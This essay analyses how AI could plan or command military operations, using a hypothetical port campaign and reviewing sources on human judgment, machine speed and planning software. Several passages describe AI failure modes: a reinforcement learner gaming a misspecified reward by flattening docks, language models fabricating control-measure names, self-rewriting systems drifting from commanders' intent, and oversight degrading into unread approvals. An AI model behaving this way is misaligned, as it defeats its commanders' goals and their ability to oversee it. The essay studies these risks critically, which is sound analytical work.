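Suppose the staff at Maren, after seeing the fuel trucks, estimates a 19% chance that the silent division will relieve the port. For simplicity, this example ignores the other division. Destroying the bridges is a loss of 30 points whatever happens, because the task force will need them later. Leaving them standing does no harm unless the division comes and traps the landing force between itself and the garrison. If the commander counts that disaster as a loss of 100 points, the expected loss from leaving the bridges is 19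 points, which is less than 30, so they should stand. At 200 points the expected loss is 38, so the aircraft should take off and destroy them. The prediction is the same in both cases, and the commander can't work out which value is right from any amount of drone footage.

### Sorting the work of a headquarters

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether someone can state clearly what counts as a good result. The table applies their scheme to four tasks at Maren.

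| Task at Maren | Data | Judgment | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule supply trucks from the beach | Plentiful, since loads and distances are on record | Clear: deliver the most fuel by a set day | Machines |
| Pick out enemy vehicles near the bridges while the enemy jams the drones | Sparse | Clear: hit tanks and spare everyone else | Machines only at some risk |
| Compare three plans using thousands of reports | Plentiful | Difficult: a fast victory may wreck the harbor | People and machines together |
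| Decide whether the landing is worth the risk | Sparse | Difficult | People |

In the second row, a machine with an exact goal but poor information may efficiently attack the wrong target. Goldfarb and Lindsay put planning in the third category and command in the fourth. Operational planning includes some of both, so people have a large role in it under their scheme.

Tasks can also move between categories during a campaign. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy facing a machine that is good at one problem to change the problem. If the enemy at Maren began moving tanks among columns of refugees, the data would get worse and the judgment harder. An army that had automated the task on the first day would need someone to notice that the conditions for automating it no longer held.

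In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed as favoring machine learning. The conditions include large sets of examples, clear feedback and a problem that changes slowly. Lindsay finds that only one, a tolerance for error, looks easier to meet in war, and even that disappears in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue.

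One condition on the list is that the task should not require long chains of reasoning that draw on wide background knowledge. The concern about long reasoning is largely out of date, since machines now do research mathematics. The shortage of data and the shifting aims are harder to dismiss, because they come from war itself. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile defense program. Parnas objected that the software would have to work the first time, in a battle nobody could rehearse realistically. A system for commanding a major war would face the same difficulty.

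### The brigade at Fort Polk

Three captains on the staff of the 3rd Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division, tried splitting the work this way during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. They reported in a 2026 account for the Modern War Institute that the brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. Army headquarters are supposed to use no more than a third of the available time for planning and leave the rest to subordinate units. At this pace, a staff could follow that rule for an operation that begins about three days after the mission arrives.

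The brigade gave AI five jobs:

1. It read the division's order and listed the tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines. Officers checked the list, and the brigade sent its battalions a full warning order within an hour.
2. During mission analysis, a separate tool pulled facts from the documents into a structured draft. Officers still had to judge the assumptions and risks.
3. It turned speech into an order. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's format.
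4. Once the officers had settled the plan, it drafted timelines, warning orders and tables for coordinating units. Every change to a plan forces changes in these documents, and keeping them consistent by hand takes a lot of a staff's time.
5. It produced awkward questions. The brigade executive officer had it ask, for example, what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early, and took the questions into a planning meeting.

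The captains consider the third job the most important because a commander's meaning often gets lost when somebody else writes it up. They argue that the time saved went to understanding the problem and deciding what risks to take, but they do not report how many hours were saved or how the staff spent them.

The AI also made mistakes. It gave units the wrong designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement), and made up names for control measures that were not in the division's order. Its estimates of movement times were off by thirty to sixty minutes. At Maren, an error of that size could leave the airborne brigade at the bridges waiting for help that, according to the order, had already arrived. The section chiefs caught these errors because they insisted on checking the output, but the account cannot show how many others they missed.

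The plans officer worked out the courses of action by hand at the map, with the commander and the operations officer, and the staff did not ask AI for any. The captains chose to work this way, though they call it the most important finding of the rotation. Nobody could compare the officers' courses of action with a machine's, because the machine produced none.

The rest of the evidence has limits too. No similar brigade planned the same missions without AI, and the captains give no figures to support their statement that most brigades plan more slowly. They also took part in the rotation, and one of them was the brigade's innovation officer. The tools ran on unclassified networks with good connections and no enemy attacks. A brigade fights at the tactical level, so its success with orders provides little evidence about designing a campaign. The rotation does show that officers can use generative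 AI within the Army's existing procedure to produce usable orders, provided they check the results.

### Other places to draw the line

In a "centaur" team a person directs the machine, while in a "minotaur" team the machine directs the person. Barry and Wilcox, who propose the "neocentaur" in an article for the Modern War Institute, want strategic leaders to avoid minotaur teams entirely. They would permit such teams at the operational and tactical levels, but only when leaders deliberately choose them.

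They see the greatest risk at the operational level, where a headquarters is close enough to the fighting to be short of time but still has to come up with new ideas. One division operations officer told them that it is often easier for a short-handed staff "to edit than create." They would therefore keep purely generative tools for course of action decisions away from planning and supply teams. They want travel times, fuel and ammunition calculated by deterministic software, which gives the same answer each time, or by one of the hybrid systems they recommend.

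The errors at Fort Polk support the part of the argument about calculation. Movement times belong to the science of control, and an ordinary program can compute them reliably, so a headquarters has little reason to leave them to a language model. The other part, that generative tools will suppress new ideas, was not tested there.

In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) are more concerned with how many people a headquarters needs. They would shrink the part that produces information, starting with the running estimates, and largely keep the part that coordinates the information and takes responsibility for it. A smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and gives off fewer signals for an enemy to detect. They point to Air Force planning experiments and to Agent Network, a Pentagon system launched in June 2026 that turns intelligence into options within seconds but leaves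 people to select the targets.

They acknowledge that a small staff has less spare capacity when a network link fails or a section chief is lost, and they propose trying the idea in a pilot headquarters first. The brigade's experience at Fort Polk suggests another drawback. The brigade depended on experienced section chiefs to catch the machine's mistakes, and those officers probably learned to recognize a bad estimate by producing many estimates themselves. A pilot would have to run long enough to show whether a smaller staff can still train such people.

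*AI for Military Decision Making* (April 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines when commanders should rely on a decision support system. They need to know what the system is for, whether its training data justify its conclusions, and how well people and the system perform together. Predictions about people deserve less trust than predictions based on physical laws because, CSET says, they lack accurate models and direct observations. By this standard, the staff at Maren could rely on a machine's estimate of how long a convoy will take but should be wary of its forecast of when the garrison will surrender.

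CSET recommends that commanders specify when, where and for what purpose their forces may use a system. Operators would train and qualify on it, units would renew their certification regularly, and a designated officer would record failures. This would let an army extend a system's role as evidence accumulates. CSET also says that questions such as "What will the enemy do?" involve uncertainty that nobody can remove, so they still require human judgment. But that uncertainty, like the scarcity of data on nuclear crises, also limits a general's forecasts.

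Pfaff similarly distinguishes "puzzles," which have a right answer that more data can help find, from "mysteries," which have no right answer. Pfaff expects machines to take over most puzzles, such as locating the enemy, while soldiers spend more time on hypotheses about what the enemy intends.

### Judgment as setting priorities

Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, is more precise about what officers must keep. Denzel, a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan, defines judgment as imposing priority when a force cannot meet all the demands on it. At Maren, the government wants the port quickly, in working order and with few deaths. If the task force cannot achieve all three, somebody has to decide which one to give up.

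Denzel and other planners at U.S. Forces Japan used large language models in real campaign planning, including Anthropic's Claude on a classified network. The models let them produce competent plans with little effort, but the plans tended to weight objectives evenly and make no clear sacrifice. Denzel reports seeing staffs treat such a plan as a decision. The planners found the models more useful for generating several ways of framing the command's work and seeing where each failed.

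U.S. Forces Japan has military, diplomatic and alliance duties under different authorities. Each frame the machine produced organized these duties by favoring one role over another. The planners eventually recommended that the commander stop looking for a single frame and accept three roles, each with its own missions and priorities. The failed frames were useful because they revealed a conflict that a single polished plan would have hidden.

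The case illustrates Denzel's definition slightly awkwardly, since the commander declined to rank the three roles. It also uses AI earlier in the process than Fort Polk did. The captains reserve framing the problem for the commander, while Denzel has machines propose the frames and officers criticize them. Both arrangements count as decision support, but they differ greatly in how much the machine influences what the commander considers.

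### Ability or authority?

Supporters of dividing the work often mix two kinds of reasons for keeping certain tasks human, one about ability and the other about authority. The captains write that no machine can adequately understand a problem, visualize a fight or accept risk, but their rotation did not test this claim about ability. They also write that machines cannot be given the authority to accept risk and sign orders, because command responsibility is what officers are commissioned for.

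Denzel's argument is mainly of the second kind. He calls the limit on AI "structural, not technical" because an authority has to assert priorities, which can't be found in the data. A language model can rank speed, the harbor and casualties in seconds if an officer asks, but the ranking has no standing until a commander adopts it. The models' preference for balanced plans is a separate matter, since better instructions or later models might remove it.

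The economic model does not settle the question of ability either. Agrawal and colleagues state in a footnote, "we assume that only humans can do judgment." They defend a related assumption on the grounds that, apart from rudimentary experiments in closed settings, AI had no way to work out what people value. That defense was reasonable in 2018, but developers now routinely train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which is a rough way of learning what people value, so the assumption needs a new defense.

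Officers and economists also mean different things by "judgment." Goldfarb and Lindsay use the word only for deciding how much outcomes are worth. The captains say that developing courses of action takes tactical imagination, knowledge of doctrine, a feel for terrain, an understanding of the enemy and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. Only the last of these is clearly judgment as the economists define it. Anticipating the enemy is mostly prediction, which the economists expect machines to do cheaply.

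The model does not include imagination. Like Bayes' theorem, the equation only ranks options that somebody has already listed, so it could rank Grant's march inland at Vicksburg only if someone had listed it. Goldfarb and Lindsay give a good reason to keep people in charge of values, but their economics does not show whether an army should have people or machines invent the plans.

### What better prediction does to the boundary

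Better prediction can make judgment less important in a particular case. Suppose new drone footage shows the silent division digging in on the hills, and the chance that it will relieve Maren falls from 19% to 5%. The expected loss from leaving the bridges up is then 5 points if the commander values the disaster at 100, and 10 points if the value is 200. Both are below 30, so the bridges stay up and the commander no longer needs to choose between the two values.

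In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, better prediction can make effort spent on judgment more or less worthwhile. Usually the effort becomes more worthwhile, because a good prediction saves the decision-maker from valuing outcomes in situations that will not arise. But if the decision-maker can value outcomes very quickly anyway, prediction and judgment become substitutes. In a second paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) find that better prediction raises the returns to some types of judgment and lowers the returns to others. They also find that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

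Agrawal and colleagues also consider a world with many possible situations. A machine can handle the common ones, because somebody already knows the right response and a programmer can encode it. It can also handle situations that no one can predict well enough to treat individually, because the best available response is a standard default. People handle the situations in between, which a machine can recognize but for which nobody has decided the response in advance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore write that it is "not at all obvious" that people have the advantage in the most complex tasks.

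As prediction improves, machines recognize more situations and people at first have more judgments to make, as Goldfarb and Lindsay expect. But Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people could study the record of those judgments and program some of the responses into machines, which could then do that work without a person.

The commander at Maren could start this process by ordering the destruction of both bridges if more than forty armored vehicles approach the river before day nine. A machine could apply the order at three in the morning on day six without waking anyone. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that specifying judgment in advance can lead to automation, and note that it encourages leaders to concentrate decisions at the top. The commander would have delegated the decision to strike, even though the values behind it were the commander's.

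These economists have since become more cautious about what will stay human. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write that tools for thinking "may or may not be complements to judgment," depending on their type. In a magazine article, *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), they add that more sophisticated AI may change which forms of judgment remain scarce. Lindsay, whose 2023 article still treats judgment as a human task, wondered in a Georgia Tech news release when judgment would be automated, or whether parts of it never could be.

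Orders written in advance fail in cases nobody foresaw. If refugees are on the bridge when the forty-first vehicle appears, the machine must either ask someone or use earlier orders and guidance to estimate what the commander would want. Better prediction would improve that estimate too, because a machine can also try to predict a commander's values. An army that still required the machine to ask would have to show that such estimates are wrong too often, or hold that only the commander has the right to decide.

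## The argument that machines will plan and command

Some writers predict that machines will direct campaigns. An army loses time when its machines must stop and ask the commander, and these writers expect it to lose wars because of the delay. Others put less weight on speed and expect machines to take over much of officers' work because they will produce better plans.

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art*, Pritchard (2019) complained that American policy on military AI dealt mainly with equipment and ethics and offered no theory of how to fight with it. Pritchard, a US Army major, dropped the usual assumption that a person stays "in the loop," approving each action before the machine takes it. He proposed the concept of "grip," which describes how much autonomy a machine has and how far people and machines exchange roles. A commander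 would move between forms of grip as the situation changed. Later versions of the argument let the commander adjust much less once the fighting starts.

### Lacey's "last order"

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, gives one of the boldest versions in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026). He makes three claims about wars after 2030:

1. AI will control military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early engagements.
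2. Any force that keeps people in the loop, or even "on the loop" (watching, and able to step in), will lose.
3. Officers must therefore understand war as deeply as they possibly can.

The second claim goes further than companies that sell military AI usually do. As Lacey describes it, Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) would keep people on the loop to set objectives and intervene when necessary. Lacey thinks a force that slows down for a person to intervene will be shattered at that moment.

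He imagines a war that opens with millions of AI agents attacking and defending computer networks and satellites, while drones attack in waves of millions. Some drones are sent only to be shot down and report what hit them. Agents at tactical, operational and strategic levels direct the rest. If a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones attacking the first, a tactical agent reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. If losses in the Taiwan Strait become too heavy, an operational agent can bring in forces from other regions or abandon the strait.

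Abandoning the strait would sacrifice one aim for another, the kind of choice Denzel reserves for somebody with authority. Lacey answers that the commander will already have made that choice. Today a commander's intent is a short statement, but Lacey's version probably runs to tens of thousands of pages and amounts to the war plan. Officers and AI write it together in peacetime, test it in thousands of simulations and keep it up to date. When war begins, it becomes the only order the commander gives the system. Officers need deep knowledge of war before the war starts, because the decisive battles will end before anyone can learn from them.

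For Maren, such a document would have to specify how many casualties an intact harbor is worth, whether the answer changes as winter approaches, and what to do about refugees on the bridges. It would also have to include moral limits that older plans could leave out because their writers trusted commanders to apply them. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, people would still supply the payoffs while the machine did nearly everything else.

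Lacey limits his prediction. He thinks people should still decide whether to start a war, since false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. General AI may prove brittle when it meets something outside its training data. The side that loses the opening exchange may refuse to give up, and both sides may run out of drones and missiles, after which armies would have to fight for the ground. His case for complete machine control is therefore much stronger for an opening campaign of strikes than for the months that might follow.

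### General AI and obedience to intent

Besides the decisive value of speed, the prediction depends on general AI arriving soon and on its doing what commanders intend.

Lacey expects general AI by 2035. He starts from forecasts by the heads of AI companies, takes the latest, 2030, and doubles the wait. These executives know the technology well, but they also sell it. Doubling their estimate adds a margin but no evidence. Lacey replies that a delay would make little difference, because the US military has recorded so many exercises, tests and simulations that developers can train an AI specialized in war, which he says "may arrive before Christmas." This fallback lacks much of what made the original prediction persuasive. A general AI might cope with an enemy who changes the problem, but Lindsay and the defenders of human creativity have most reason to doubt a system trained on past exercises.

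The machine must also follow the intent in situations that the people who wrote it did not foresee. A longer document covers more cases but gives its authors more chances to contradict themselves. An article on AI agents in War on the Rocks points out that a person placed under a commander becomes answerable to that commander, while a machine does not. It concludes that commanders must own every authority and every risk, and should develop trust in agents by watching how they perform when cut off from headquarters.

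Such trials could reveal an agent that misreads its orders. Lacey, however, describes systems that rewrite themselves during the war and may fight ten times better by the end of the first day. Trials would reveal less about these systems, because the army would no longer be using the version it tested. Lacey assumes that the improved system will still follow the intent, and the rest of his scenario depends on this.

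### Competition between states

Even a government that distrusts machine command may adopt it for fear that an enemy will do so first. Hill and Gerras (2024), both of the US Army War College, argue this in the last part of a three-part series. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

Hill and Gerras think Russia and China have additional reasons to automate. Both have shrinking working-age populations, so machines could replace soldiers they will not be able to recruit. Authoritarian rulers also worry about coups, and a machine is less likely than a general to lead one. Each government may share Western doubts about letting machines make lethal decisions but still conclude that holding back is too dangerous if its rival might not. Hill and Gerras think moral objections have rarely stopped new weapons. They have more hope for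 arms control once both sides have the technology, and they want the United States to negotiate from a position of strength.

Competition explains why states might hand command to machines, but it does not show that doing so would help them win. If machines turn out to be worse commanders than humans, the first state to adopt them will have helped its enemy. *Beyond Linear Planning* (Liikola and Blomvall, 2025), which is enthusiastic about AI, warns that China seems to expect a great deal from a single technology, and calls this approach common and often flawed. The argument from competition therefore needs separate evidence that machines command faster or better, and that the advantage is large enough to matter.

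### How much of a campaign is decision time?

Fast decisions matter when drones fight drones. But at the operational level, forces spend most of their time sailing, marching, unloading and fighting, and deciding sooner does not increase a ship's speed.

Suppose that retaking the province around Maren requires 55 days of movement, supply and combat, whoever does the planning. Suppose also that the campaign involves five major decisions, such as how to take the port and when to advance inland. The headquarters needs 24 hours to plan each one, about as long as the brigade at Fort Polk needed for an order. Subordinate units then take 48 hours for their own planning, in line with the Army's one-third rule. If planning delays the force by D days in total, the share of the campaign spent on decisions is

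D / (D + 55)

| Planning that delays the force | Delay (D) | Length of campaign | Share spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headquarters' planning only | 5 days | 60 days | 8% |
| All planning by the headquarters and its subordinates | 15 days | 70 days | 21% |
| The same planning, with four-fifths of it done while the force is moving or fighting | 3 days | 58 days | 5% |

A machine that planned instantly would shorten the campaign to 55 days in each case. The last row is probably the most realistic, because headquarters already plan the next operation during the current one. A joint headquarters may need longer to plan than a brigade, but even if all the planning times tripled, the share in the last row would rise only to 14%.

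A small share of the time, such as one day out of about sixty, can still decide the outcome. If the task force lands on day four, it takes Maren between day nine and day twelve. Enemy reinforcements arrive on day ten. If the four days are equally likely, the task force has a one in four chance of taking the city before they arrive. Landing a day earlier would move the range to days eight through eleven and double the chance to one in two.

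But this gain depends on the division waiting for a plan. If the ships need all four days to reach the coast, finishing the plan in a minute will not bring the landing forward. How much machine speed helps therefore depends on which decisions are holding up the force and how often saving an hour or a day would change the result. A commander can learn little about either from the staff's average speed.

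The 2026 war with Iran is a rough test of how much speed helps in practice. According to Lacey, AI systems made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 340 a day. The strategist Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed again, even with AI's help. The war cannot refute Lacey's scenario, because Iran did not have the general AI he imagines on both sides, but striking faster evidently did not ensure the campaign's success.

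### Surprise attack, missile defense and small delays

Defenders of the speed argument can reply that the next war may not allow 58 days. Scale AI argues that Russia could win without a long war by outpacing NATO in the first 72 hours, seizing ground and daring the alliance to take it back. A 24-hour planning cycle would take a third of that time, and the full 72-hour cycle in the example would take all of it.

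The reply is good, but it supports fast planning more clearly than machine command. Scale AI blames delays on NATO's large staffs and its need for consensus. AI might do the staffs' work, but it cannot consent to war on behalf of an allied government. NATO governments could also agree on some responses in advance, with or without AI, and leave a human commander to choose among them. Scale AI also proposes agents that work under human authority, so even this vendor claims much less than Lacey's second claim does.

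The case for machine command is stronger in missile defense. A missile that travels two kilometers a second and appears on radar 300 kilometers away will arrive in two and a half minutes. Lacey argues that systems must be ready to defend themselves without authorization, or a country might lose the first battles before its president could decide anything. Many people who oppose machine command could accept this, because intercepting a missile is a narrow task with a clear goal, unlike designing a campaign.

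In an earlier part of their series, Hill and Gerras argue that small human delays add up. In a network of sensors and autonomous weapons, one late approval means the next decision is based on old information, so it is worse as well as late. An officer who had to approve 1,000 actions a day, at two minutes each, would need more than 33 hours to approve one day's actions, so the backlog would grow. Adding officers would help if the actions were independent, but not if each had to wait for the one before.

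Hill and Gerras expect people in this position to improvise by approving actions in batches, accepting recommendations without looking at them, or changing the system's settings without permission. The army will still report that people are in control, although the machine will be making the decisions. Hill and Gerras therefore doubt that people and machines working together will outperform machines alone at this pace, even if people have some abilities machines lack.

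Their argument works best for tactical decisions, which are numerous and depend closely on one another. The Maren campaign has only five major operational decisions, so spending a few hours on each would not create the same backlog. The task force could let machines direct its drones and still have its commander decide where to land. The two levels do affect each other, since a plan that depends on winning the drone fight will fail if slow approvals lose that fight. But an army can solve that problem by delegating only the drone fight. By contrast, Johnson expects the spread of AI to have strategic consequences that make human involvement more important.

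### Planning with many agents

Better plans might justify machine command at the operational level even if speed alone does not. Liikola and Blomvall, two officers who write from a Finnish perspective, propose replacing step-by-step planning with a "multiagent system," a group of AI programs with different roles that share their work. They complain that under current methods a staff predicts the enemy's actions well in advance, fixes a plan in stages and struggles to change it when the prediction fails.

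They would make AI agents members of the planning team, filling two or three places in a team of six. Some would act as planners with different kinds of expertise, so that the team looked at the problem in more than one way. Others would continuously generate possible enemy actions, including improbable ones, or translate between specialists who think in different terms. An agent could also help the team's leader choose a planning method. At Maren, the agent in charge of enemy options might keep proposing that the silent division's retreat is a ruse, long after tired officers had stopped considering it.

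The plan would always remain open to revision. Agents would read incoming reports around the clock, update their picture of the enemy, and simulate thousands of courses of action. Liikola and Blomvall treat even objectives as provisional. They would also have the agents track how the enemy's critical points shift, rather than plan around a fixed "center of gravity," Clausewitz's term for the source of an enemy's strength. When a drone filmed the fuel trucks leaving Maren, the agents would rework the options immediately rather than at the next planning meeting.

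The commander's remaining role is less clear. Liikola and Blomvall say that people move from carrying out the work to overseeing it, that humans remain responsible for checking the machine's information, and that the human role "remains decisive." They also doubt that AI can supply the empathy and social understanding that leadership requires. But elsewhere they write that agents may act as leaders, carry out plans and even set operational objectives. They mention only briefly that the system may adjust tactics in real time if it has sufficient authorization, but the commander's role depends largely on this condition. Agents that revise the plan and wait for approval are supporting the commander, but if units act on each revision as it appears, the agents are commanding a large part of the campaign.

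Continuous revision also disrupts the units carrying out the plan. Battalions need time to turn a plan into their own orders, and drivers already on the road cannot follow a plan that changes every hour. An army would need a rule for when a better plan is worth the disruption, and choosing that rule would be part of the commander's work.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. Liikola and Blomvall cite research by Nathan McNeese and colleagues in which teams that included AI were more efficient and had better shared awareness of the situation than all-human teams in simulated emergency response. Liikola and Blomvall did not test the kind of planning team they describe. Wilcox and Metcalf, writing in Military Strategy Magazine, report that experiments with Army staff officers found language models unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering over long periods. A constantly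 changing campaign plan requires all of these abilities, though the finding applies mainly to agents that consist only of a language model.

Liikola and Blomvall rely more on history. On February 27, 2014, Russian special forces without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea, while Moscow denied any involvement. Foreign governments and journalists did not know how to classify what they were seeing, and within 19 days Russia had annexed Crimea after a rigged referendum. Liikola and Blomvall call this a "paradigmatic surprise," an action the victim cannot understand with existing concepts. They think AI agents could have helped defenders recognize the operation sooner.

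Perhaps machines could have devised the operation, but people did, so the case is better evidence of human inventiveness than of a machine's. Liikola and Blomvall also accept that surprise does not win wars by itself. Argentina surprised Britain in the Falkland Islands in 1982 and still lost, because it had no effective answer when Britain adapted.

### Originality from search

A machine might produce an original plan by trying more possibilities than people do, without anything like coup d'oeil, the ability to grasp a military situation at a glance. Officers learn from experience to dismiss most options early, which saves time but also eliminates the rare unorthodox plan that would work. For example, Sherman, a very good general, would have rejected Grant's plan for the Vicksburg campaign.

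Suppose the task force at Maren has eight major units, and each can take on one of five tasks at one of four times. Each unit then has 20 choices, so there are 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, possible plans. Nearly all are useless, but a staff develops only about three. A machine can generate candidates, simulate each one against the enemy's likely responses, keep those that score well, vary them and try again. Because it selects plans by their scores, it can find a good but strange plan that no one had reason to try.

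Games provide the best evidence that this works. Hill and Blair point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players within hours. During AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, experts first thought the program's 37th move in one game was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. AlphaStar, which played the video game *StarCraft II*, used strategies that a top player called "unimaginably unusual." *StarCraft II* is closer to war than Go because players cannot see everything their opponents do.

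These programs show that originality does not require a human mind, at least in games. The method is harder to use for a campaign. A machine that tests 10,000 plans for Maren covers only about one in every 2.6 million possible plans, so it needs reliable scores to choose which to test next. Those scores come from a simulation. Grant's march would score well only if the simulation let an army survive without a secure supply line, but if the simulation made this too easy, such marches would score well everywhere. A strange plan with a high score may therefore be brilliant, or it may exploit a mistake in the software.

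The machine also searches only among the options its designers allow. A list of tasks for military units would probably not have included seizing a parliament in unmarked uniforms while the government denied involvement. Search can combine known actions in ways nobody has considered, which covers much of operational art, but search alone cannot invent a new kind of action.

Hill and Blair accept that commanders will often be unable to understand the most creative plans. They suggest that armies rely on agreement between several independently developed AIs, much as artillery crews fire only when separate calculations match. If the systems disagree, people investigate. Requiring agreement would catch many errors, but it may also filter out the plans that make search attractive, because the other systems are unlikely to find a plan that one found by luck among billions. Having the other systems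 try to defeat the plan might work better than having them find it. Systems that share a faulty simulation would still agree on a mistake.

### Does strategic reasoning have to be human?

In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, defines strategy as the purposive calculation of how ends relate to means, in pursuit of political objectives, when other actors respond and the outcome is uncertain. He does not specify who or what does the calculating, whereas some people reject the argument for machine planning and command because they consider strategy inherently human. Smith also sets aside whether AI understands anything as people do, because his analysis concerns what the systems can do.

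The definition does not show that machines can make strategy. Smith distinguishes judgment from intelligence and, like Goldfarb and Lindsay, holds that judgment becomes more important as machines take over more of the analysis. He leaves open whether AI can only assist judgment or might eventually exercise it. He writes about strategy, but the same reasoning applies one level down, to operational art, which American joint doctrine also describes as relating ends to means. A case for excluding machines from campaign planning therefore still has to rest on their ability or authority.

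Hill and Gerras want to settle whether AI is able to command by having it compete with human experts in simulations of complex and uncertain battles, with the standard set at "better than the best." But they already advise the United States to assume that AI will surpass human commanders, and would accept the opposite conclusion only after what would probably be decades of failure and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. An army that doesn't share their confidence can still use their tests. It can give officers and machines the same mission, then ask experienced judges to score the plans without knowing which came from machines.

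## How machines make plans, and how the plans compare with officers'

No army has published a blind comparison of that kind for a whole campaign. The closest is a series of US Air Force experiments in 2025 that gave military personnel and AI tools the same small planning problems. The tools were far quicker, and in the last experiment the best of them also produced far fewer unworkable plans. How far these results apply to a campaign like Maren depends on what the Air Force measured and how the software makes plans.

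### Writing a plan with a language model

The most familiar method is to give a general-purpose language model the mission, the intelligence picture and the relevant manuals, and ask it for courses of action. The model writes these piece by piece. COA-GPT, an early system of this type from the Army Research Laboratory, appeared in 2024.

COA-GPT is still an experimental testbed, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). In July 2026 the laboratory took it to Fort Irwin, California, for the Army's largest experiment. COA-GPT's program manager considers conveying a commander's intent to the software a major scientific hurdle, so leaders can now sketch on a shared map as well as type. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but the article reports no results on the plans'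 quality.

A staff can work this way without building its own model. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a team that gave an existing model the doctrine and operational documents a human staff would use. In another exercise described in Small Wars Journal, instructors laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map because language models are weak at geography. They also made the model enter its plan in a spreadsheet with fixed headings for phase, grid square, unit, task and purpose, so that other software could read it.

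A model can propose novel plans because its training text covers far more campaigns than any officer could study. If the staff asks for ten ways to take Maren, the model may combine a deception from one war with a river crossing from another. Giving the model doctrine makes its plans usable, but also pulls them toward what the manual recommends, which an enemy who has read the manual will expect. A bigger weakness is that a model can write a fluent plan without accounting for distance, fuel or time. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single model can write a plan that is coherent on the surface but physically impossible to carry out.

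### Matching forces to tasks

An optimizer starts from numbers instead of text. The staff lists its forces and tasks and gives each pairing a value, and the software looks for the assignment with the highest total:

maximize Σ v(i, j) × x(i, j)

Here v(i, j) is the value of giving task j to force i, and x(i, j) is 1 if the plan makes that pairing and 0 otherwise. Constraints rule out impossible plans, such as one that sends the same unit to two places at once.

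Suppose the Maren task force has one drone unit and one helicopter unit. One must watch the bridges and the other must protect the landing ships. The staff scores the drones 8 on the bridges and 6 with the ships, and the helicopters 7 on the bridges and 2 with the ships. A planner who starts with the highest-scoring pairing sends the drones to the bridges, which leaves the helicopters with the ships and gives a total of 10. The opposite assignment gives 13. The better assignment is easy to see with two units but impossible to see with two hundred, where an optimizer may find a combination that no planner would have tried.

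An optimizer searches only the tasks people have entered, so it cannot suggest a feint toward the smaller harbor if nobody listed one. The values are also fixed, but an enemy who notices helicopters over the bridges may move air defenses there and make that pairing worth much less than 7.

### Learning by trial and error in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, software plays through a simulated operation many times and receives points, called "reward," for what happens. It gradually changes its behavior to maximize the expected total. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation, rather than a single fixed plan. A policy for Maren would cover what to do if the enemy reinforcements came early, late, or not at all.

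Reinforcement learning suits military decisions, in which a commander acts, learns something and acts again. Schadd, Berman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* that an older technique, dynamic programming, can in principle find the best policy for such problems but becomes impractical as the number of possible situations grows. Reinforcement learning finds a good approximation instead. Their NATO research group, drawn from eight countries, reviewed 20 applications meant to support human decision-makers. Most defense research on reinforcement learning has other purposes, such as flying drones.

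Trial and error produced the strange but effective moves of AlphaGo and AlphaStar, so this method has the best record of originality. It needs a simulator and a reward that somebody has to define. If the software earns 100 points for holding Maren by day ten and loses one point for each vehicle destroyed, it may learn to flatten the docks, because the reward doesn't include keeping the harbor usable. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes a human version of this mistake. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense during much of the Vietnam War, relied on counts of enemy dead, which proved a poor guide to whether the United States was winning.

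A simulator can easily hide enemy units, but it is harder for it to reproduce the other things Schadd and colleagues include in the fog of war, such as false information planted by an enemy and true information that arrives late. They add that psychological factors still matter as long as people are fighting. Huang and colleagues write that a policy often fits its training environment so closely that it performs badly when the weapons or the deployment change. An army might therefore have to retrain the policy during a war.

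Designers can also combine these methods. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a system for planning staffs that combines explicit rules, which officers can inspect, with learned models, which adapt better but are hard to explain. The researchers caution that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how mature existing military systems are. The Air Force has not disclosed how the tools in its experiments worked.

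### Generating a plan and then attacking it

IFPV, which Huang and colleagues developed at Zhengzhou University in China, shows in more detail what a combined system does. Its task is a simulated air raid, in which bombers must destroy a defended target while fighters escort them and keep the defenses busy. The system works in five stages:

1. A "Pathfinder" agent reads the commander's intent and proposes several routes that avoid the worst threats.
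2. An "Analyst" runs each route forward quickly and estimates the chance of success, the likely losses and the time required.
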